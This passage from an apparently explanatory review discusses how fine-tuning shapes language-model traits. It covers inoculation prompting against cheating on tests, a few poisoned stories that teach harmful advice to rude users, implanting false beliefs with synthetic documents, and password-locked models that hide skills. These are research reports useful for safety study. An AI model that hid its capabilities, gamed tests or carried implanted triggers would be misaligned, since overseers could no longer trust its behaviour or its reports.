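Inoculation prompting turns the comparison between insecure and educational code into a general method. Researchers leave the training replies unchanged but add an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction at test time. Marks and colleagues explain its effect the same way they explain the effect of the educational dataset.

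Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The same answers taught the model different habits depending on which trait the training instruction mentioned. When the instruction said that the model always responds in Spanish, the model later answered in capitalised English, which never appeared in the training data. It did so 75% of the time under a test prompt that asked it to be concise and 35% of the time under a more general one. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, at least 96% of the replies under either prompt were in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

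In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings with at least five seeds each. In one setting, they trained a base model only on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before it.

Both teams checked whether any change of prompt would have the same effect. In the experiment by Wichers and colleagues, instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a request not to use C#, did much worse. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared a prompt that told the model its code often contained subtle errors with an almost identically worded placebo that did not mention them. Only the first prompt reduced emergent misalignment. The drug-recall team could use the same kind of control by adding an instruction to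 volunteer warnings to one version of the demonstrations and an equally long instruction about spelling to another.

Tan and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation that doesn't refer to character. An instruction that requests a behaviour makes the reply more probable under the model, so training changes the weights less. On this account, the inoculated model may just have learned less, without inferring that the speaker is innocent.

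The evidence for this account is mixed. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings, as the simpler explanation would predict. But in the base model trained on cheating programs, the instructions produced no cheating before training and still worked. The wording could also matter in ways neither explanation predicts. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to flatter users after training, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

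In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German replies. When these replies came with a neutral prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when they came with Alice's prompt, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob even though the replies came with Alice's prompt. This last comparison is imperfect, because without the first stage the model had not learned to speak Spanish as Bob. Alice's prompt also had a weaker effect in a similar experiment that used capitals instead of German. Still, facts learned earlier can evidently affect whether a habit spreads, and this would appear as an interaction in the four-run design.

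An inoculated model may still show the trait under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler answers with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained without this instruction gave Hitler as their name in 31% of replies. Of the ten inoculated models, four never did and three others did in at most 1% of replies. When the test prompt included the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters raised it substantially. Inoculation had mainly changed when the persona appeared, so a low rate on neutral questions does not show that training failed to teach the persona.

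### Traits from characters in stories

In the experiments so far, the assistant itself expresses the trait in its replies. *Story Imprinting* shows that the assistant can also pick up traits from human characters in the stories it is trained on. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one about people.

One experiment used stories with the same dialogue but different narration. In the stories, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets or offers emotional support, and body language suggests which task the character enjoys. The researchers removed stories that stated the preference outright. They trained Kimi-K2.6, a chat model, on 4,000 stories of each type with four seeds, then asked it to choose between tasks. The training tasks did not include logic puzzles or comforting media, such as romance novels.

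| Narration in the training stories | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36% | 38% |
| No sign of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Character seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Character seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The advice was the same in every version, so new skills or facts about spreadsheets can't explain the differences. The transfer to puzzles was uneven, with a rise of 25 points over the neutral stories in one direction and a fall of only 4 points in the other.

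A small number of stories can be enough to change a model's disposition. In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful character who gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 trained on this set gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The drug-recall team's "new facts only" run could have the same problem, because its news items might quote pharmacists who warn everyone. The 4 points attributed to the facts might then be due to those quotes. The team could remove people from the documents, or replace the cautious pharmacists with indifferent ones, and see whether the 4 points disappear.

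The assistant adopted traits most readily from characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, when someone told characters not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the two animals swapped. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often.

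The researchers argue that these results complicate the persona selection model, because stories about other people are not direct evidence of who the assistant is, and a habit of mentioning bees is unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pretraining. The researchers suggest that the model links the habit to an internal state that the stories and the test conversations share.

Under the persona mixture, training could also have changed p(y|z, x) for a whole class of personas. The model would have learned that helpful people tend to mention bees, much as it learned about the drug recall, and then applied this to the assistant as a helpful character. In that case, the bee habit would partly reflect new information. One could test this with a version of the team's informed comparator, by telling the untuned model in its prompt that helpful people have this habit and checking whether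 it starts mentioning bees too.

### Preferences without new facts

Training on preferences can, in principle, leave a model's knowledge of the world unchanged. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer one question, about their favourite sports team. One version was trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative.

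The models then rated their support for nine political causes or positions from 0 to 9. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both tuned models spread their answers more widely, and their typical answer changed on several questions. For example, they often gave the US immigration enforcement agency a 0, where the original model gave it a 5. But the two tuned models mostly resembled each other. Both became more favourable to the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and also supported abortion.

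This result counts against the regional hypothesis, since the answers were mostly the same across regions. It doesn't explain why the models changed in the same way. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions, which the original model tended to deny having, or that they may have become less coherent. When he asked for reasons, some replies contradicted the rating or made no sense, and this problem was worse in the coastal model.

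Terry reports no run on neutral material and no repeated seeds, so the study can't separate these explanations. A "neither" run could train a model on equally short answers to questions about which city a team plays in. Another run could train a model to state a preference for teams chosen at random from the whole country. If only the second model changed its political answers, the likely cause would be training on stated preferences. If both changed, the format or general damage from training would be a more likely cause.

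Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular artistic preferences, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and trained others to express popular ones as a control. Only the models with unpopular preferences became misaligned on the standard questions. Learning to state preferences was therefore not enough to cause misalignment in this experiment, though it could still be enough to change answers about politics.

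### Whether a demonstration can be free of information

Arguably, the "demonstrations only" run also adds information, because every reply shows at least what the speaker does. Marks and colleagues would agree, since they treat every training example as evidence about the speaker. No training run can therefore isolate a disposition from all information. Even the supposedly neutral dialogues show an assistant that likes to explain how medicines work.

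The four-run design only needs to distinguish information about the world from information about how the speaker responds to it. If a persona is a rule for responding to facts, then evidence about that rule is what should change the persona. The 25 points in the example measure the effect of replacing a rule that adds explanations with one that adds warnings, not the effect of introducing a character where there was none.

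The objection is stronger when demonstrations also change beliefs about the world. Suppose many of the dialogues contain warnings that patients on a certain medicine should avoid grapefruit juice. The risk is not new to the model, but so many warnings may raise its estimate of the risk, and a higher estimate would justify more warnings without any change in character. Spreading the demonstrations over hundreds of different risks would make such an increase less likely. The team can also ask all four models how dangerous the juice is. If the "demonstrations only" model gives a higher estimate than the "neither" model, the team can put that estimate in the "neither" model's prompt and measure how many of the 25 points it accounts for.

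## When the new facts are about the model itself

The four-run design works only if the drug-recall team can sort its material into facts about the world and demonstrations of a trait. Some sentences fit both groups. Suppose the team's assistant is named Linden, and one of the documents includes the sentence "Linden tells patients about risks they haven't asked about." This is a fact about a product, with no example of a warning. But a model that learns this fact, and has also learned that it is Linden, may start warning people.

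### Answering in German without an example

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a description alone can produce the behaviour it describes. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with its own rule. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong answers, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its telephone code. None of the texts about these seven contained a sample reply. The researchers then gave the model a chatbot's name and an ordinary question in English, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would. The model had to recall the description and act on it without first reasoning in writing.

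After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, against 2% for the untuned model, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks helped only when the training data also contained paraphrases.

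Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but they followed the descriptions less well than large models did. Part of that gap comes from skill at the tasks themselves, since small models also did worse when the instructions were in the prompt. The drug-recall team therefore can't assume that a model that correctly describes Linden will behave like Linden, or that a model whose behaviour hasn't changed failed to learn the description.

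In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best average score was 9%. But with one prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts.

Pangolin's German is not evidence of a new character. GPT-3 could already write German, and a base model needs no belief about itself to continue a text in which Pangolin speaks next. The informed comparator also accounts for the result. If the team adds the sentence about Linden to k′ and tells the untuned model that it is Linden, that model will probably warn patients too.

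### Acting on a belief and having a habit

A model trained on the Linden documents might warn patients for one of two reasons. It may have learned that it is Linden and that Linden warns people, and be acting on that information. Or training may have made warnings its direct response to medical questions, so that they no longer depend on the description of Linden. If a persona is a rule for responding to facts, the persona has changed only in the second case.

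To use this distinction, researchers need a working definition of belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. A sentence that a model merely repeats wouldn't count as a belief, because a belief should combine with goals and other beliefs to produce different actions in different situations. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining opens the door, and isn't trying to change what the owner thinks.

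Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues seems to show a description turning into a habit. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. The reward was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where the first term scores how positive the review y is, from 0 to 1, and the second is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A control model had the same training except for the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the data.

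The control model learned to write more positive reviews but never learned to earn the reward for German, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The model trained on the description of Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. These are averages over 50 combinations of random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The description led the model to try writing in German, which it would otherwise almost never have done.

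After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The researchers conclude that the description was crucial for finding the reward and that the model ignored it afterwards. The model could have formed a habit, or it could have come to believe that every chatbot answers in German, because it was never penalised for using German under another name. Asking it in English which of the chatbots speaks German would help to distinguish these explanations.

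### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The team has to implant a belief about Linden before it can study how that belief affects behaviour. Slocum and colleagues do this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which has four steps.

1. The researchers write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists the types of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises its drafts.
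3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. They leave the tag out of the error that training reduces, so the model doesn't learn to write it.
4. They fine-tune a finished chat model to predict all of this text, as in pretraining. The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim.

Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions. A team studying the model's character could easily mistake this side effect for a preoccupation with the subject.

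For Linden, the universe context would cover when the developer introduced the warnings and how users reacted. The documents must not contain sample replies, because these would train the behaviour directly. The context should also leave out anything that would justify warnings under any name, such as patients dying because nobody warned them.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of four kinds, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

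| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

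The study compared synthetic documents with two other methods: the most effective of 20 system prompts written to make the claim convincing, and AlphaEdit, which directly alters the weights associated with individual facts. It tested how widely each model used the claim, how well the claim withstood challenge, and how the network represented it.

In the first test, the models did tasks that depended on the implanted claim but didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. Prompted models and models trained on documents used all but the egregious claims consistently, while edited models mostly did not.

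The methods differed more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims. In one prompt, which began "You were just finetuned on something false," they asked the model to reason from first principles. This barely reduced belief in the models trained on documents but reduced it substantially in the prompted ones. The document-trained models also usually held their position through four turns of argument with a second model, and sometimes tried to persuade it. In Qwen3-32B, tested on six of the claims, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the belief either.

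The third test used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or a prompt. Since the model abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, checking for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that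 the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

A fictional drug recall should implant well because it is plausible and nothing in pretraining contradicts it. The team would still need the untuned model's answers for comparison, because the untuned Llama already agreed with many of the false claims about recent events. It did so because the events had been surprising and the false claims were that they hadn't happened.

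Unlike these other claims, a claim about the model itself can become true because the model believes it and acts on it. Believing that cakes bake at 450°F doesn't change how cakes bake, but a model that believes that Linden warns patients makes this true if it acts on the belief. So the truth of the description can't show whether the model first learned the belief or the behaviour. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims, and they note that their results may not extend to values or to large systems of belief.

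Smith and colleagues warn that beliefs implanted with synthetic documents remain open to role-play and depend on context. One of Slocum and colleagues' own models used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Smith and colleagues suspect that a belief's stability depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it.

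### Separating the belief from the habit

The team can test the two explanations by training one model only on documents about Linden, another only on dialogues that contain warnings, and a third on both. The documents contain no sample replies, and the dialogues never mention Linden. The table gives invented rates for how often each model adds an unrequested warning, compared with 5% for the untuned model.

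| Test condition | Documents only | Dialogues only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the assistant as Linden | 40% | 42% | 60% |
| The prompt also denies that Linden volunteers warnings | 14% | 36% | 43% |
| The prompt gives the assistant another name | 9% | 40% | 41% |
| The prompt names Linden, after training that removes the belief | 7% | 38% | 39% |

**Denying the fact.** The team adds a notice that Linden no longer volunteers warnings. The rate falls by 26 points in the model trained on documents, as expected if it was acting on the description. It also falls by 6 points in the model trained on dialogues, which was never trained on the description, probably because that model treats the notice partly as a request to stop. The team can attribute the difference, about 20 points, to the belief.

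Persistent warnings would be harder to interpret. They might come from a habit, but the model might also not accept the notice, since beliefs learned from training documents withstand challenge. The team should ask it, in the same conversation, whether Linden still volunteers warnings. If it answers no and keeps warning patients, a belief that Linden volunteers warnings can't be the whole cause.

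**Changing the name.** If a model warns patients because it thinks it is Linden, it should stop when it thinks it is someone else, whereas a general habit should continue. The test therefore requires a name the model will believe. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The claim was not this persistent when the prompt told Gemini to "pretend" or gave it a much less plausible identity. In a separate test with more theatrical characters, telling models that they could stop role-playing almost always brought back their original identity. If the drug-recall model keeps warning people as "Rowan", the team should check whether it still thinks it is Linden.

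A habit can also depend on a name, as it did in Tan and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob. This is why the dialogues in the team's experiment don't mention Linden. If a model's training did pair the name with warnings, the team could use Berglund and colleagues' harder test and identify the assistant only by its maker. The warnings should then stop if they come from a habit triggered by the word "Linden", but continue if they come from a belief about the company's assistant.

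**Asking in the third person.** The team gives the model the new name and asks it how Linden would reply to a patient. The model trained on documents should include a warning in Linden's reply and leave it out of its own. The model trained on dialogues should warn patients in its own replies but predict nothing in particular about Linden's. If a model describes Linden accurately but doesn't act like Linden even when the prompt gives it that name, it may not have connected the description with itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to an actor with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that he needs a daily medicine but won't look for it until he realises the story is about him.

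**Removing the belief.** The team can train the model further on documents that attribute the warnings to a different product, then repeat the original test. If the belief is gone, any warnings that remain are the best evidence of a habit. To check that it is gone, the team should ask the model both to describe Linden and to judge statements about it. The extra training may also weaken habits, and the team can measure this effect by giving the dialogue-trained model the same training. In the example, that model drops by 4 points.

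The third model depends on both. Its warning rate is about 40% under a new name and also after the belief is gone, so roughly two-thirds of its warnings don't need the description. Without a record of its training data, the first row alone would have suggested a single strong trait.

The result determines what the team should compare the model with. If the warnings depend on the belief, the description belongs in k′. If the warnings continue without the belief, training has changed a disposition, though it has not necessarily added a new character.

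### A description that makes a trait easier to train

The two causes can also work together during training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied whether a model can use descriptions it learned earlier to explain behaviour it encounters later. Abduction means inferring the best explanation of an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained.

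The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, a version of Albatross, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. As in the earlier study, they checked that the descriptions contained no examples of the behaviour.

In the first experiment, the researchers put sample replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, then asked for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in 49% of cases with no samples and in at least 84% after one or more German replies. The method failed for the other two chatbots and for GPT-4o mini. Replies full of vowels made GPT-4o even less likely to call itself Axolotl.

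The second experiment trained the behaviour itself. Most text already contains some words that begin with vowels, so Imran and colleagues could increase the proportion gradually over seven rounds of fine-tuning, each on 50 replies. The proportion rose from 30% to 40% in the first round to more than 90% in the last. None of these replies mentioned Axolotl. After four rounds, half of the words in the informed GPT-4o's own answers began with vowels. A GPT-4o without the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach that level. In GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

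The comparison is less well controlled than Berglund and colleagues' film-review experiment, because the control model had no training on descriptions. The informed model had therefore seen 900 extra questions and answers, which also made its replies shorter. Training the control on descriptions of three different chatbots would have removed this difference. The study also tested gradual training on only one behaviour, so it supports the idea that a description can speed up learning but gives a poor estimate of how much.

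The model's answers about its name complicate the explanation. The rate at which it called itself Axolotl rose in the first two rounds, then mostly fell, and from the sixth round was lower than before any vowel training. But its use of vowels jumped in the fourth round and stayed above the control's. This resembles an accidental version of the test that removes the belief. The description may have helped to start the behaviour, which then continued as a habit. Or the later training may have made the model forget how to answer questions about its name without erasing what it had learned about Axolotl. Imran and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

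They propose two mechanisms for the inference. The model may first work out the rule behind the replies and then recall which chatbot follows it. Or training may have placed the name and the rule so close together in the network's representations that replies that activate one also activate the other. Only the first would let the model answer which chatbot could not have written the replies, or whether it has an amphibian's name. These questions also help distinguish a belief, which should combine with other knowledge, from a simple association.

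In the drug-recall team's four-run design, a description of Linden would probably appear as an interaction. The same dialogues would produce more warnings in a model already trained on text about a character who gives them. The team could then mistake an ordinary trait that was learned faster for a new trait. They could check whether the models differ in anything besides speed by training them all to the same rate of warnings and then comparing their behaviour elsewhere.

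A model may also have to choose between conflicting descriptions, for instance when a company notice calls Linden cautious and a forum post calls it careless. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions from two invented news sources that disagreed about what each chatbot does. The training data also included unsourced descriptions of some chatbots, each agreeing with one of the two sources. When 75% of these unsourced descriptions agreed with the same source, the model gave that source's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. This experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

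### From behaviour to self-description

A trained behaviour can also influence what the model states about itself. Imran and colleagues cite *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) for the finding that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to show. A model trained only on dialogues in which it volunteers warnings might therefore report that it does this, even though no training text described this behaviour. So an accurate self-description doesn't show that a belief caused the behaviour, because the behaviour may have come first.

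A model's reports about itself would be an easy way to measure its character if they were accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested their accuracy in *Strangers to Themselves*. They ran twelve models through nine sets of behavioural tests, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different conditions, such as different school subjects. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

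When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, compared with 0.16 for their predictions about capable AI agents in general. When they saw the exact test questions, these figures rose to 0.24 and 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with a given model's behaviour. The predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants tend to behave, but little of how the models differ from each other. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" was on harmful behaviours, where it lowered the predicted rate by about 15 percentage points when the models had only the description.

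Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach models self-knowledge. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 examples in which the model had to predict a property of its own answer to a prompt, a method taken from Binder and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on new kinds of example before and after training, and the correlation between the models' reports and their measured tendencies.

| Model | Correct about a single answer | Correlation for general tendencies |
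|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict single answers, but their knowledge of their general tendencies hardly changed. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the network already represents features of its next answer while producing it, so training only has to connect those features to a report. A general tendency exists only as a pattern across answers in many situations, so no single pass through the network contains it.

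This is consistent with the finding that models can describe behaviour they have just learned. A single strong habit that runs through the whole training set is easier to detect than a moderate tendency that varies from subject to subject. The drug-recall model might correctly report that it volunteers warnings but be unable to report that it does so far more often with elderly patients.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on how readily the models agreed with statements, this tendency shifted, most of all in Llama. The researchers therefore measured it again after training.

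A second check showed that a model's self-knowledge can appear to improve because its behaviour has become more typical. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41 after this training. But the correlation for predictions based only on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.12, so only the remaining 0.29 could reflect knowledge specific to Gemma. The drug-recall team can apply the same check to Linden by asking the untuned model how often an AI assistant would volunteer a warning. The team would then count the tuned model's self-report as informative only where it predicts Linden's behaviour better than the untuned model's answer does.

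## Passwords and newly taught skills

The inventory of the drug-recall data also listed a skill (converting a dose from one drug to another) and a trigger (a reference code that always precedes a terse reply). Training on either can make a model do something it never did before, which is easy to mistake for a change of character. The model may have been unable to do it before rather than unwilling, and only unwillingness concerns character.

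### Inability and unwillingness

Suppose a patient is switching from one blood-pressure drug to another. The fine-tuned model works out the equivalent dose without being asked, and the untuned model never does. Fine-tuning may have made the model more helpful, or the untuned model may have been just as helpful but bad at the conversion.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't use it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening lines of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, the model always changed the subject. This doesn't show whether it could have continued the instructions.

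A model's mistake can also look like a personality trait. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. A person who did this might seem contrary. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple questions about sums, and fails to reconcile that bias with the knowledgeable character it is portraying.

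The model's own explanation for failing a task may be unreliable. Developers who want an assistant to keep its system prompt secret could train it to say that it doesn't know the contents, or that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues point out that claiming not to know is untruthful, and predict that training on this reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. After such training, "I don't know how to convert that dose" would be poor evidence that the model can't do it.

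The drug-recall team can remove the need for the skill by including the correct conversion among the case details in both models' prompts. If both models then mention the conversion equally often, the new skill explains the original difference. If only the tuned model mentions it, training has probably changed the model's tendency to include information it wasn't asked for.

### Password-locked models

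To test methods of uncovering hidden skills, researchers need models whose skills they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability. For example, a prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

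The researchers collected good answers to a set of problems and poor answers from a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weaker model otherwise. The finished model could still write good programs, for example, but only for users who gave the password.

Next, they tried to recover the skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one group of problems often restored performance on other groups too, even when each group had its own password.

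A failed attempt to recover a skill is weaker evidence than a successful one. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model often stayed well below its real ability, no matter how many it saw. Rewarding correct answers recovered most of the programming skill but worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that there was little to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the skills they hid may be unusually easy to recover, because they had trained the models to perform well on the same tasks.

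Later work has supported and extended these results. *The Elicitation Game* introduced a training method that hides skills more robustly. Prompting still revealed them on multiple-choice questions, but steering the model's internal activity did not. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Such a small number of parameters can't store much new skill, which suggests that the pretrained models already had most of it.

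### What a password adds

The capable model could already write programs, and pretraining text includes plenty of bad code, so fine-tuning only has to teach the link between the password and the good answers. The training data paired prompts that lacked the password with a weaker model's answers, so the poor answers don't show that the model has a motive to hide its ability.

However, a password can lead a study using the informed mixture to reject the ordinary explanation. Suppose a careful programmer has 95% of the weight when the password is present and 5% when it is absent, with a careless one taking the rest. The password then raises the odds of the careful programmer from 1:19 to 19:1, a 361-fold increase. Before training, the password meant nothing and the odds were the same in both conditions. No single set of weights fits the new behaviour, and neither does multiplying each persona's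 old weight by a factor that is the same in both conditions. The study would therefore report behaviour outside the mixture, although the mixture included both programmers from the start.

The team can avoid this error by allowing one set of weights for prompts with the trigger and another for prompts without it:

p1(y|x) = Σ_z w_z(t) · p0(y|z, k′, x)

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if absent, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The weights must still be the same for all questions within each condition. With three personas, the equation now has four free weights instead of two, so the team has to measure more behaviours to test it. The team can also state the rule in the untuned model's prompt, for example that a terse pharmacist should answer questions with the reference code. If the untuned model then behaves like the tuned one, training has added a rule for choosing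 between personas the model could already adopt.

### Measuring how much training taught

The number of demonstrations that a model needs is a rough guide to whether training drew out a skill or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more exact measure, Excess Description Length:

EDL = Σ_i [ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*)]

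In this formula, x_i is the i-th training question, y_i is its answer, and θ_{i−1} is the model's weights just before it trains on that example. The loss ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, so the loss is high when that probability is low. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

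Each term compares the model's loss on an answer it hasn't yet trained on with the finished model's typical loss on a new answer. The sum estimates how much generally useful information training has moved from the examples into the weights.

Suppose a model has losses of 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 on four dose conversions, and a final test loss of 0.5. Then

EDL = 3.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 4.0 nats

A second model improves more slowly, with losses of 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, and reaches the same final test loss:

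EDL = 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8.0 nats

Both models start and finish at the same level, but the second takes in twice as much information. The difference is clearer if we calculate EDL per example for training sets of different sizes. In the table, we assume that the test loss after each example equals the loss on the next one, and is 0.5 after the fourth.

| Training examples | EDL per example, fast learner | EDL per example, slow learner |
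|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

According to Donoway and colleagues, a steady fall is typical of eliciting an existing skill, while an initial rise suggests teaching a new one. When a model already has the skill, the main uncertainty is which kind of answer the user wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which is wanted. This also helps explain why a single demonstration often unlocked a password-locked model.

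*Bits That Count*, an empirical study that uses the measure, found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues also preview an experiment in which teaching models multiplication beforehand made a related task behave like elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled whether the models already knew multiplication.

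A model may learn the format of an answer much faster than its content, so the first drop from 4.0 to 1.0 in the drug-recall team's measure might only show that the model has learned to write "The equivalent dose is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the answer that contains the result. The measure also depends on the training method, so the team should use the same optimiser and learning rate in every run it compares.

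### Why the measure misses arbitrary facts

Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL is zero when the training labels are random and unrelated to the test labels. If there are k equally likely labels, the model's loss on a new one is ln k both before and after training. Over n examples, EDL is therefore about n ln k − n ln k = 0, even if the model has memorised every training label.

Suppose the team teaches a model the batch numbers of 100 unrelated drugs, each drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities. Each number contains ln 1,000 nats of information, or about 6.9, so the model has memorised about 690 nats. This doesn't help it predict the batch number of a 101st drug. Its loss there is still 6.9 nats, and EDL stays near zero. If the model has become overconfident, its test loss may rise and EDL may be negative.

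EDL therefore measures general skills but not arbitrary facts. A value near zero doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new, so the team still needs its inventory of facts. The result also depends on the test questions. If they cover the same 100 drugs in different words, the memorised numbers help, and EDL can be well above zero.

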